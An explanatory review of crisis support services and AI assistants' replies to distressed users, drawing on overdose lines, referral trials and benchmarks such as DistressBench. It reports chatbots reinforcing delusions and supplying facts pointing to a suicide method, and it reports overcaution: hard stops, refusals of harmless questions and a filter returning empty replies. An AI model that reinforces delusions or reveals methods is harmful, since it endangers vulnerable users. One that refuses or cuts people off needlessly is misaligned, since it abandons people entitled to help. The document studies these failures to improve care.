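Never Use Alone is a US phone line for people who are about to take drugs alone. According to *Overdose Detection Technologies to Reduce Solitary Overdose Deaths* (2023), the operator first asks for a name (which can be false), a phone number, the caller's exact location and the substance, then stays on the line until the risk of overdose has passed. The operators have used drugs themselves. They don't lecture callers, and they send an ambulance if a caller stops responding for more than 30 seconds, according to the University of Arizona's *Never Use Alone Line*. One operator told WAMC (2023), a public radio station, that detecting an overdose by phone is not a perfect science.

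Canada's National Overdose Response Service follows a similar order. Rioux, Taplay and colleagues (2024) explain in *Implementing Canada's first national virtual phone based overdose prevention service* that the operator and caller agree on an emergency plan before the caller takes anything. The plan includes the address and whether to send an ambulance or a trusted person with naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. The caller also unlocks the door and puts any pets away.

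Never Use Alone reports that it has taken 6,600 calls and sent for 46 ambulances, and that every caller who overdosed was revived. The Canadian line recorded 6,528 calls by March 2023, including 3,994 from people who wanted company while using drugs. There were 77 poisonings and no deaths, which staff confirmed with follow-up checks. These records are impressive because people who overdose alone have nobody to call for help. But neither service has a comparison group, some of these callers would have survived anyway, and people careful enough to call may take fewer risks than those who don't.

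About a quarter of calls to the Canadian line were for mental health and peer support rather than protection from overdose. Many frequent callers had been banned from other crisis lines. The service eventually limited each person to four support calls a day, of forty minutes each, to protect its capacity.

TripSit is an online chat where unpaid volunteers help people who are having a bad time on drugs. Its guide advises volunteers to first greet the person calmly, preferably in their own words instead of with the automated welcome, and then ask what the person took, how much and when. They should remind a frightened person that the experience will end, and suggest slow breathing or a change of room or music. If an overdose is possible, they should recommend only immediate medical attention. If someone is suicidal and isn't improving, they should refer the person to a suicide hotline.

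TripSit's guide calls reassurance the primary aim, but also warns that "No information is usually better than wrong information." Reassurance and accuracy can conflict, because volunteers have to judge whether a frightened person is panicking or in physical danger without being able to examine them, and a calm but mistaken answer could delay an ambulance. Drug forums have the same problem. *Harm reduction and knowledge exchange*, a 2014 study of such forums, found that members warned one another about dangerous combinations, but also asked experienced users to identify substances from photographs or descriptions, which is unreliable. TripSit's guide reports no outcomes, so it shows what volunteers have learned from practice but not whether their approach works.

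### A group for people with chatbot-related delusions

The Human Line Project supports people whom chatbots have drawn into delusions, and their families. The project's founder started it in March 2025 while his uncle was in hospital, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. It now runs an online chat with members available at all hours and holds four video meetings a week. Peoria Public Radio (2026) reported that the group had about 200 members by January 2026. Its moderators include people who have been through such an episode themselves.

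At first, members of the group spent much of their time studying chat transcripts and learning how language models work. Michigan Public (2026) reports that peer support is now the main focus, and that moderators make clear it doesn't replace professional therapy.

Arguments also changed how the group admits people. Futurism's *Reality Check* describes newcomers who were still deep in a delusion and argued with members that it was real. Moderators now meet people by video before letting them in. New members write an introduction, and they soon see how closely their story resembles everyone else's.

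This resemblance is itself evidence about the false belief. A man who thinks a chatbot has revealed a great discovery to him alone may dismiss any argument about physics, but he will find it harder to dismiss a room full of people whose chatbots told them much the same thing. The group has found that this works, though none of these reports includes measured outcomes. Because the group screens new members, its success with them is also little evidence of what would help people who are still too convinced to join.

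### When facts don't help

Reassurance works best when a fact can settle the fear, as when someone having a panic attack learns that it will pass. In obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety, the fear comes back after reassurance. Cognitive behavioural therapists explain this as a loop in which the relief of getting an answer leads the person to ask again, so they never find out that the doubt would have faded without one. Exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, has people face the doubt and resist asking.

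Suppose a new father keeps having unwanted thoughts of hurting his baby, and asks an AI assistant whether this makes him dangerous. It may be a great relief to learn that such thoughts are common among new parents, and that being horrified by them is typical of obsessive-compulsive disorder. But by the ninth time he asks that night, another answer probably contributes to the problem. A friend would have become tired or suspicious by then, but an assistant will keep answering as long as he asks. It would do better to point out kindly that he has asked several times and the relief never lasts, and to suggest that he leave the question open for ten minutes and tell a doctor about the pattern.

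An assistant can't diagnose anyone, and a repeated question sometimes contains something new. If the father now says he wants to act on the thoughts, or that he hears a voice telling him to, he needs urgent help. The assistant should stop repeating the reassurance but still check each new message for changes like these.

Psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence, so a better argument is unlikely to succeed, and arguing can make the person trust the helper less. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often arguing makes a delusion firmer. Agreeing is clearly worse. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. If someone believes the neighbours are sending signals, an assistant can respond to the fear ("that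 sounds terrifying, and you haven't slept") and say once, calmly, that it doesn't believe they are. It can then turn to sleep, safety and who else could help.

Statistics can also sound dismissive. If a woman writes that she can't imagine surviving her divorce and is told that most people recover, that may be true, but she might take it to mean that her case is ordinary or that she is making a fuss. Information and advice also had an unfavourable association in De Choudhury and Kıcıman's Reddit study, though the result was inconclusive.

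### Does company have to come before correction?

Many helpers believe that people have to feel heard before they can take in a fact. Successful crisis chats support this, since they move from listening to planning, and safety planning often follows the same order. In *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults* (2026), a pilot trial, clinicians first discussed the story of each participant's recent crisis. They then used a curve of how suicidal risk changes over time to explain the reason for a plan, before helping the person write one. Everyone in the trial received this session, so it did not test whether the order matters.

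There are clear exceptions, in which information comes before company or without it. Overdose lines collect facts before they offer company, because a caller who loses consciousness can't give an address. The readers of the first-person article had no company. One Human Line moderator recognised his own delusion while reading a newspaper article about another man's, before he had spoken to anyone in the group.

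The rule is too broad. The overdose operators ask for facts and don't correct anyone, and the moderator realized on his own that the article applied to him. Listening first seems most important when a helper wants to contradict someone or give advice they didn't ask for. If a person asks a direct question, such as whether a crisis line will call the police, making them talk about their feelings first would be evasive. In an emergency, the urgent question comes first.

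Researchers could test this fairly easily in text by giving people the same facts and the same sympathetic sentences in two different orders, then comparing their distress and what they did next.

### What an assistant should tell people and what it should withhold

Ajmani and colleagues suggest that a responsible reply from an AI assistant makes a person in crisis more ready to take a positive step and less likely to take a harmful one. They base this standard on accounts from 53 people who had used AI in a crisis and interviews with 16 experts. Accuracy alone is not enough to meet it, because a correct paragraph about depression could leave someone no more ready to do anything.

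Accuracy still matters, and a person in distress is poorly equipped to check it. When an assistant makes a factual claim that affects someone's safety, it should name a source they can look up, such as a particular health service's page. It should do the same for hotline details, which may be wrong or out of date. When it doesn't know something, it should say so and explain what that means for the person. It can't tell from a chat whether chest pain is panic or a heart problem, or whether something a person has swallowed is dangerous. In either case, it should send them to emergency care or a poison control service rather than judge the risk itself.

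AI assistants should withhold information that a person in crisis could use for self-harm. Spahn and colleagues left measures that limit physical access to means of suicide out of their review because the evidence for them was already strong. Withholding information applies the same idea, but it has less direct evidence behind it, and a determined person may find the information elsewhere. The case for it is that many suicidal crises pass, so even a delay can save a life, while the person loses little by not getting an answer.

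A dangerous question can look ordinary, so blocking certain topics isn't enough. Ajmani and colleagues describe a test in which a message mentioned losing a job and then asked for everyday local facts that could point to a method of suicide. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, provided those facts. Either half of the message would have been harmless alone, so an assistant has to consider the whole conversation and, when it is unsure, ask whether the person is thinking about suicide.

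When the assistant refuses a request, it can say plainly that it won't help because it is worried about the person, and then ask what has happened today. It can also return to the last part of a safety plan and ask whether the person has access to anything they have thought of using, and who could look after it for now. It should not add any detail the person hasn't mentioned.

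## Does giving someone a hotline number get them to human help?

Some people who see a crisis line's number use it, but most don't. Uptake ranged from fewer than 1 call per 100 times a search advertisement was shown to about 40% of the people who answered a peer support app's follow-up survey. Addressing people's reasons for not calling increased uptake in one randomised trial and made no difference in another. Even when people call and the crisis line refers them to mental health care, about half or fewer have used that care two weeks later.

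### Where people drop out

A number leads to help only if the person gets through six steps:

1. noticing the number
2. believing that it is for people like them
3. being willing to talk to a stranger about this
4. making contact, which takes a phone, some privacy and some energy
5. getting an answer
6. staying in the conversation and taking up any further help it leads to

The losses multiply. If 80% of people got through each step, only 26% would complete all six.

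People can miss a hotline number that is right in front of them. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) notes that eye-tracking research has found that people tend to ignore anything on a web page that looks like a banner. People may come to skip a hotline number just as easily if an assistant puts one at the end of every sad conversation.

Others see the number and decide it's for somebody worse off. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch 113 line's website, and 70% score in the severe range. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the line. When the researchers asked people with severe suicidal thoughts why they might not want to talk to a counsellor, the most common answer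 was that their problems weren't serious enough.

Some people leave a crisis service before they get help, and others have to wait. On a Canadian suicide prevention platform that Spahn and colleagues reviewed, many users left when asked for personal information at intake. Hoffberg and colleagues report that when observers monitored ten Californian hotlines in 2014, helpers put an average of 7% of calls on hold, and 26% at the worst centre.

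### What people did after turning to an AI assistant

Ajmani and colleagues give the fullest account of what happens between a chatbot conversation and human help. Several of them work at Microsoft, which makes the Copilot assistant. In May and June 2025 they recruited US adults through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, and paid each $50 to write about a memorable time they turned to AI in a crisis. They received 53 valid responses and also interviewed 16 experts. Six of the experts were clinicians, and most of the others were advocates for groups such as young people and rural communities.

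Trouble with another person set off 40% of the crises, a worsening mental health condition 28%, and feeling generally overwhelmed 25%. Only four people (8%) described active suicidal ideation.

Respondents gave three main reasons for choosing AI:

- **Access:** 32% had no professional or peer available at the time, including some who had a regular therapist.
- **Fear of judgement:** 33% expected the people they might have told to judge them. One was LGBTQ, had not come out, and lived among people they described as homophobic.
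- **Fear of being a burden:** 26% did not want to load their crisis onto another person.

In principle, a crisis line addresses all three. It is open at night, callers don't have to give their names, and the people who answer have chosen to do so. But respondents found a chatbot easier, and one wrote that it "took the least amount of effort". More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three of the 53 said they were often or always likely to contact one.

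Most people used the assistant to vent (44%) or to get advice (19%). Afterwards, 60% took a constructive step: 22% tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers count as a sign that the danger had eased. That is plausible for someone who was exhausted, but sleep can also mean the person gave up on getting help.

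None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the assistant kept recommending one. One became frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to bed.

This result comes from a small and unusual group. Even if 5% of such people contacted a helpline, about one in 15 samples of 53 would include no one who had. Many respondents were not suicidal and may not have thought helplines were for them. All respondents found the survey through a mental health charity, and 79% were satisfied with the AI conversation they described, so people who had very bad experiences with a chatbot are probably missing. The researchers did not see the conversations and had no comparison group showing how many people would have rung a friend or therapist anyway.

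The 60% also needs some care, because it includes coping alone. Only 38% turned to another person.

### Bridge conversations

Ajmani and colleagues conclude that many people are not ready to act on a referral when they receive it. They borrow the stages of change model from behavioural psychology, in which a person moves from contemplation (admitting there is a problem) through preparation to action. Someone who tells a chatbot about a crisis has reached contemplation, but a chatbot that replies with a hotline number treats them as ready for action.

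The researchers therefore propose "bridge conversations" for the stage in between, in which the assistant helps the person pick someone to contact, practise what to say and decide when to say it. It might say, "Let's figure out one person you could reach out to", instead of only giving a number. The experts they interviewed also suggested giving details of local organisations, mentioning how common such distress is, and offering a calming technique to anyone who isn't ready to talk to a person yet.

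One expert had used the same approach in sexual health. She designed an online quiz for people who were putting off an STI test, and wrote each question to teach them something about testing and bring them closer to visiting a clinic.

Specific questions matter because general advice can be badly suited to someone's situation. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with, so "talk to someone you trust" would not have helped. An assistant that asked who they had for support would have learned this.

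Bridge conversations are a proposal that the survey did not test, and the researchers say they may be unsuitable when someone needs emergency help. The researchers also warn about people who come to rely on the assistant and avoid everyone else. Preparation could make this worse if a person rehearses a difficult call every night and never makes it. An assistant should therefore ask what happened with the last plan before helping with another.

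### Hotline notices in search engines

Search engines have shown helpline notices above the results of suicide-related searches since about 2010. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) analysed searches from the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The notices were not associated with any change in which results people clicked on, or in whether they later searched for suicide methods or for help. Cheng and Yom-Tov found no sign of harm and recommended keeping the notices.

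This study could not count calls to helplines, because a person who reads a number on the screen and dials it leaves no trace in a search log. It therefore can't support the claim Ajmani and colleagues cite it for, that referrals from search engines mostly fail to get people to use helplines. The effect of the notices was also hard to isolate, because Bing showed them in the United States and the United Kingdom but not in Hong Kong or Taiwan. Onie and colleagues mention US reports that notices have sometimes increased calls to the hotline by 10%.

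Researchers can count the calls that an online advertisement leads to. For 16 days in 2019, Onie and colleagues tracked a Google advertisement that appeared when people in the United States searched for terms related to suicide. Google showed it 16,505 times, and people clicked on it 664 times. Those clicks led to 101 calls to the national hotline, which is 15% of the clicks but only 0.6% of the showings. Google charges only for clicks, and the total came to $13.57 per call.

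Some of the people who clicked had probably scrolled past a free notice with the same number. But the campaign had no control group, so some callers might have found the hotline without it. The figures also don't show how many calls a counsellor answered.

A second advertising campaign, in Australia, linked to a website with personal stories and calming activities as well as hotlines. People whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts or intent clicked on the advertisement 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for people who searched for help. But those who did click were at least as likely as the others to use something on the site.

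Referrals after online questionnaires need testing too, because we shouldn't assume that every referral is harmless. Among 126,060 people whom Bing had led to mental health screening tools, those who used tools that recommended in-person care were about 1.7 times as likely to search later for ways to end their lives. This doesn't show that the referrals did harm, since people weren't assigned to the tools at random, and tools that recommend in-person care may attract people who are already more unwell.

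### Answering the reasons not to call

Koko, a peer support app that also ran the Tumblr courses, tested whether a short automated exercise could make people more willing to use a crisis service. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, reports the results. Morris co-founded Koko.

In August and September 2017, Koko randomly assigned every new user to one of two versions of the app. Software then picked out 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators handling uncertain cases. All 1,580 users saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then carried on using the app.

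The app asked the other group, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not using a crisis service and could tap any that applied. The most common were "I just want to chat" (53.1%), not wanting the police called (42.5%) and having thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%). For each reason, the app responded with two or three sentences acknowledging the concern and correcting any misunderstanding behind it.

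A few hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the exercise group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. The exercise therefore led about one extra person in every 11 to try a service.

Only 41% of participants replied. If none of the others used a service, the rates fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a service for every 23. People at high risk were slightly less likely to reply, and the trial relied on what people said they had done. Only the exercise group had to say how likely they were to seek help, and being asked may itself have prompted some of them to seek it, so the trial can't show which part of the exercise worked.

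The Dutch trial was inspired by Koko's and had a less encouraging result. Van der Burgt and colleagues randomised 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting the 113 line. Each participant chose a reason for their reluctance. One group then read a message about that reason, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the control group read the site's usual advice. Everyone then chose between a button to exit and a button to the helpline.

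Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the group with tailored messages pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of the control group. The difference was not statistically significant. People who read a tailored message said they were more likely to contact the line later, but the line is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they did.

The trials may disagree for several reasons. Koko mostly corrected beliefs about facts, such as what happens when someone calls, whereas the main barrier in the Dutch trial was a feeling of not being ill enough, which is harder to correct. Koko also gave people several hours to act, while the Dutch trial counted only an immediate click. Finally, the Dutch control group, unlike Koko's, also had to name what was holding them back.

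In the Dutch trial, about a third of each group pressed the helpline button, although participants had said they were unlikely to make contact. On the ordinary site, fewer than 10% of test-takers open the contact page. The comparison is rough, because people who volunteer for a study may be more cooperative than most. But it may be the most useful result, although the trial was not designed to test it. It suggests that a single clear choice, right after someone has thought about their reasons, could matter more than a persuasive message.

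In its answer about the police, the Koko app told users that emergency visits against a caller's wishes are extremely rare and happen in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure may be right for all calls, but it can mislead, since about a quarter of the high-risk calls that Gould and Lake examined led to such visits. An assistant should give both figures, because someone who calls after a promise of "no police" and then finds officers at the door may never ask for help again.

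### What happens after the call

Crisis lines refer many callers to longer-term care, and those callers then face much the same steps again. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012) interviewed 376 suicidal callers and 278 other callers in crisis about two weeks after their calls. According to the paper's summary, about 50% of referred callers went on to use mental health care. Spahn and colleagues give 44% for the same study, and Hoffberg and colleagues give 41.9%. The figures probably cover slightly different groups or kinds of care.

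Callers who were already in treatment were much more likely to use mental health care after the call (76.7%) than those who were not (26.1%). Referrals therefore seem much better at sending people back to care they already have than at getting them started. Money matters too, since 59.6% of callers with health insurance used care, compared with 35.6% of those without it. Preparing someone in conversation doesn't make a therapist affordable, so a useful referral has to include something the person can afford.

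Veterans get to help much more often. The Veterans Crisis Line can refer callers to suicide prevention coordinators within the veterans' health system. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study that matched the line's records with medical files for 13,444 callers referred in 2010. Within seven days, 91% of those who had used the health system before came in for care, as did 71% of those who had not.

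This is the nearest thing to evidence for a warm handover, although the person who answers doesn't necessarily stay on the line until somebody else takes over. It probably helps that the referral goes to a named role in a system where staff can see the caller. But the study had no comparison group, and about nine in ten callers had used the system in the previous five years, so the figure for newcomers comes from a small part of the sample.

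Some crisis centres also ring people back. *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, by Gould, Lake and colleagues, covers 550 suicidal callers whom 41 counsellors at six centres called back. Of the callers interviewed, 79% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and about 90% said it had kept them safe.

The title of *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide*, a summary from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, is stronger than this evidence supports. The percentages come only from people who agreed to an interview and, like the 88.1% for the original calls, depend on guesses about what would have happened without the calls. The summary is more helpful on what good follow-up includes. Clients were more likely to call the follow-up a success if their counsellor had discussed places to go for distraction, people to ask for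 help, and using alcohol and drugs more safely or not at all.

### Four ways to refer someone

A prepared referral falls between a cold referral and a warm handover. The helper addresses the person's doubts and works with them to plan the contact. The table compares all three with follow-up contact.

| Type | What the helper does | Best evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold referral | Gives a number or link | 39.8% of the control group in the trial by Jaroszewski and colleagues who replied said they had used a service; Onie and colleagues counted 101 calls from 16,505 showings of an advertisement | Almost nothing |
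| Prepared referral | Asks what stands in the way, answers it and plans the contact | Randomised, with mixed results: 48.9% against 39.8% in the trial by Jaroszewski and colleagues, no significant difference in the trial by Van der Burgt and colleagues | Very little once automated, plus a few minutes of the person's time |
| Warm handover | Stays while making the connection and tells the next helper what is needed | Indirect: 71% to 91% of referred veterans received care within a week | Staff time at both ends, and an agreement between the services |
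| Follow-up contact | Calls or writes later | 79% of interviewed clients said it had stopped them from killing themselves | Staff time for every contact, and the person's details and consent |

The percentages measure different things in different people, so we can't use them to rank the four types. No randomised trial seems to have compared a warm handover with just giving people a number. The evidence is strongest for prepared referral, the cheapest improvement, but the two trials of it conflict.

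Cold referral is still worth doing because it takes so little effort. If 1% of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's 2025 estimate contacted a crisis line because of a number on the screen, that would be 12,000 people a week, though the lines might not be able to answer them all. Showing a number becomes a problem when it replaces the conversation, as it did for the respondent who kept hearing about a helpline and went to bed.

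Warm handovers and follow-up require a person's name or phone number, which many people turn to AI to avoid giving. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (2022) includes a sample consent form in its follow-up guidance for crisis centres. The Canadian platform's experience suggests that a service should ask for these details late and explain what they are for. Someone who refuses to give them should still be able to talk.

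An assistant could more easily follow up within its own chat, by asking how things went when the person next writes. This is weaker than a phone call, because a person in trouble may not come back. Spahn and colleagues found that outreach messages to suicidal people looked promising but had less consistent results than crisis lines.

### A cold referral, rewritten

Suppose Martin, who lives in Ohio, writes to an AI assistant at eleven at night: "Ever since the divorce I keep thinking everyone would be better off if I was dead. I'm so tired of it."

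A cold referral might read: "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. You're not alone. Please call or text 988, or reach out to a mental health professional or someone you trust." All of this is correct, but the assistant hasn't found out whether Martin is in danger tonight, and it leaves him to contact help by himself.

In a prepared referral, the assistant first responds to what he wrote about the divorce and asks whether he is thinking about killing himself and whether he might act tonight. He says he thinks about it most days but has no plan and won't do anything tonight. If he had said he was about to act, or already had, the assistant would have gone straight to emergency help.

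The assistant lets the user talk for a while. Then it says this sounds like a lot to carry alone and asks how he would feel about contacting 988. He replies that he doesn't want the police at his door and that the line is for people on a ledge.

The assistant tells him that people contact 988 about all kinds of distress, and that thinking about suicide most days is certainly serious enough. It explains that counsellors usually work out with the caller how to stay safe, but can send emergency services without the caller's agreement if they believe someone's life is in immediate danger. It adds that he can ask about this at the start, and text if he doesn't want to speak.

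Martin says he might text but wouldn't know how to begin, so he and the assistant agree on a first message: "I've been thinking about suicide since my divorce. I'm safe tonight, but I don't want to be alone with it." The assistant suggests he send it now and keep the chat open in case the reply takes a while.

It also asks who else he could tell. He mentions his sister, who has been asking how he is, and decides to ring her after work tomorrow. The assistant says it can't check on him, but he is welcome to come back and say how either conversation went. If he had refused to text anyone, it would have left the number with him and kept talking.

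The second version takes perhaps 15 minutes. Nobody has tested this exact sequence. Some people will want only the number, and an assistant should give it as soon as they ask, without making them explain themselves first.

### When the number is wrong

This preparation helps only if the number works. In *What Do AI Chatbots Have to Say for Themselves?*, an undated podcast episode, Hepburn told four chatbots that she was having thoughts of not wanting to be here. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode why it had given her no resources, it offered the old ten-digit number of the US lifeline instead of 988. The same company's text chat gave 988 immediately. The old number still connects callers to the service, but it's much harder to remember, especially for someone who has only heard it read aloud.

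On Character.AI, a platform for chatting with fictional characters, an explicit statement about suicide stopped the conversation and brought up a notice that help was available. Hepburn needed several clicks to get from the notice to a service, and a person seeking help could give up at any of them. Her test was a single set of conversations, and companies change these features often, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

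A number from the wrong country is worse than an old one. Dialling 988 in the United Kingdom won't reach a crisis line, nor will dialling Samaritans' 116 123 in the United States. There seems to be no good count of how often assistants make this mistake, but it is easy to make because someone writing in English could be almost anywhere, and their account settings may not show that they are travelling. Jaroszewski and colleagues avoided the problem by having Koko show a list of services based on the user's country.

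An assistant that doesn't know where someone is can ask, and explain that it needs only the country to find the right number. If the person would rather not say, it can point them to an international directory of helplines. It should also check the service's opening hours and whether it takes texts, since someone who shares a bedroom or is hiding from a violent partner may be unable to speak aloud. It can then agree with the person on a second option in case the line is busy or the number no longer works.

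## What do AI assistants do now when a user is in crisis?

Leading AI assistants usually answer an explicit statement about suicide with sympathy and a way to reach human help. They do less well when the person only hints, when the conversation is long, or when the person needs help getting through the next hour. Some models refuse to engage or stop inviting the person to say more, which can be harmful. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated users or copied forum posts, so it shows what assistants write but not whether it helps anyone.

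### How the companies respond

Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, universities and charities. In March 2026 it brought more than 50 people together at OpenAI's New York offices to discuss how chatbots should respond to suicide and self-harm. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* describes six common types of response that companies are trying. They range from crisis hotline referrals to techniques borrowed from therapy, such as "grounding", in which a distressed person focuses on what they can see, hear and touch.

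Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, the background paper for the meeting, compared what companies had published by February 2026.

| Company | Published approach |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Sympathy, grounding exercises and directions to a crisis line and professional care |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Software that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm and brings up a crisis banner; automated checks for replies that agree with hopeless thoughts |
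| Google (Gemini) | Redirection to crisis resources without continuing the conversation |
| Meta (Llama) | A safety filter that outside developers can choose to use |
| xAI (Grok) | A ban on promoting self-harm; Grok reportedly shares crisis resources inconsistently |
| DeepSeek | No published policy on suicide or self-harm |

A published policy is only a rough guide to what users see. That same month, Gemini answered a message about self-harm with sympathy, several coping techniques and suggestions of people to contact. Another chatbot answered a request for dangerous information with only a refusal and a web address.

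As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company put suicidal users in direct contact with a human helper or reported them to the police. OpenAI has since added a trusted contact feature, which is a step towards involving another person.

Axios' *Study* (2026) includes August statements from the three largest companies. Anthropic said that experts inform its training and that its software recognises signs of crisis and offers support in real time. OpenAI said it was doing more work with clinicians, and Google said Gemini "continues to improve". None of the companies gave a figure for how often its assistant responds well, so outside tests are more informative.

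### How DistressBench scores a reply

The most detailed of these tests is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI. It tested 25 models from ten companies on 718 English conversations. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, which cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, the aftermath of an attempt, psychosis and grief. The user writes one message in 299 of the conversations and almost always three in the other 419. The model being tested writes every reply, but only its last reply is scored.

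Each conversation has its own list of criteria, weighted from 1 to 20 by their importance in that situation. There are 6,901 criteria in all, or nearly ten per conversation. An AI model drafted most of them from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Three AI judges decide by majority vote whether a reply meets each criterion.

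Take an invented case in which a mother writes, "I haven't slept properly in weeks. The kids would be fine without me." The assistant replies, "That sounds exhausting, and lonely too. When you say the kids would be fine without you, are you thinking about killing yourself?" A clinician might have set these criteria:

- recognises that she may be thinking about suicide (weight 20): met
- responds with compassion to what she wrote (12): met
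- gives her the 988 number (18): missed
- offers a step that could make the next hour easier (15): missed
- doesn't lecture her (10): met

The weights add up to 75. The reply earns 20 + 12 + 10 = 42, so it scores 42 ÷ 75, or 56%. A model answers each of the 718 conversations three times, and its overall score is the average.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and the median score was 71.4%. Models rarely met all the clinicians' criteria in a conversation, and the median share of conversations in which a model did so was 2.3%. Replies that clinicians had edited or written themselves scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can meet the criteria. But the clinicians could see the criteria and the models couldn't, so the result doesn't show that people would outperform the models under the same conditions.

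Rein and colleagues grouped the criteria into seven dimensions. For each one, the table gives the median score and the highest score any model got.

| Dimension | What the reply should do | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moralising | Avoid shaming or talking down to the person | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Harm | Avoid dangerous suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | Show empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
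| Identification | Recognise the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Resources | Give correct crisis resources for the person's location | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | Offer steps that could reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Disclaimers | Explain that the assistant is not a clinician or a substitute for one | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models scored highest on criteria that only required them to avoid something and lowest on those that required them to act. The low score for disclaimers matters least, because the drafting software added a disclaimer criterion to every list whether or not the situation called for one, and these criteria carry only about 5% of the total weight. The weak result on de-escalation is more serious, because de-escalation is help a person could use straight away. One model already reaches 74.6% on it, so the others could probably improve.

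Rein and colleagues also examined why models leave these things out. They showed each model one of its own replies beside another that met a criterion the model's reply had missed, and asked which was better. They then revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. For missed criteria that made up 85% of the weight the models had lost, the models could identify the reply that met the criterion but had not judged it better. This suggests that many of the omissions occur because the models judge replies by a different standard from the clinicians', not because they are unable to follow the clinicians' standard. The result doesn't show which standard is better for the person.

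### Recognising a crisis but leaving out a resource

Rein and colleagues measure what they call the recognition-action gap. They take the conversations in which the model met every identification criterion and calculate the share in which it missed at least one resources criterion. The reply to the mother counts towards the gap because it recognises the danger but leaves out 988. If a model recognised the crisis in eight conversations and missed a resource in three of them, its gap would be 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%.

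Across all 25 models, the gap accounted for 12,824 of 36,337 conversations, or 35.3%. It ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

In a third of the conversations where assistants recognise a crisis, their response falls short of what the clinician wanted, but they usually still suggest a way to reach human help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations. The assistant suggested some way to reach human help in 94.5% of them, and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered no route to help in 5.5%, which is about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. Most of the responses that fell short gave general or incomplete advice where the clinician wanted a particular service or safety step.

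The scoring rule also creates some of the gap. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several messages, the assistant had earlier suggested a route to help but did not repeat it in the last reply. A counsellor who gave a caller a number five minutes ago may have good reason not to give it again.

Models scored about the same when the situation was more urgent, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning suicide or self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it.

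### Refusal and withdrawal

Saltz and Leibowicz describe a "hard stop", in which the chatbot gives a crisis number and abruptly ends the conversation. They argue that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself be a harm. A refusal can look safe because it contains no harmful content, so a test that counts every refusal as a success would miss any such harm.

Refusing to discuss a topic blocks harmless questions, while some dangerous ones still get through. Saltz and Leibowicz summarise a 2025 evaluation at the research organisation RAND, led by Ryan McBain, in which Gemini would not say how many people in the United States die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT would not name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Yet ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about how lethal different methods are. Those were earlier models, and newer ones may be better at telling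 harmless questions from dangerous ones.

DistressBench found that Claude Fable 5 refused by sending back nothing at all in up to 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user's distress was escalating, but 0.8% in those about planning suicide. The filter responsible seems to react to agitation more than to danger. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model, so people who use the Claude app may not encounter it.

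These silences also distort comparisons between models. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 overall (71.6% against 69.4%) because it left fewer conversations unanswered. In the conversations both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower (72.6% against 74.9%).

An assistant can also withdraw gradually. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client revealed seven risk factors, one per message, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The participants then marked whether each reply did each of five things: name the risk, show empathy, encourage the client to reach out to others, give a specific resource, and invite the client to say more.

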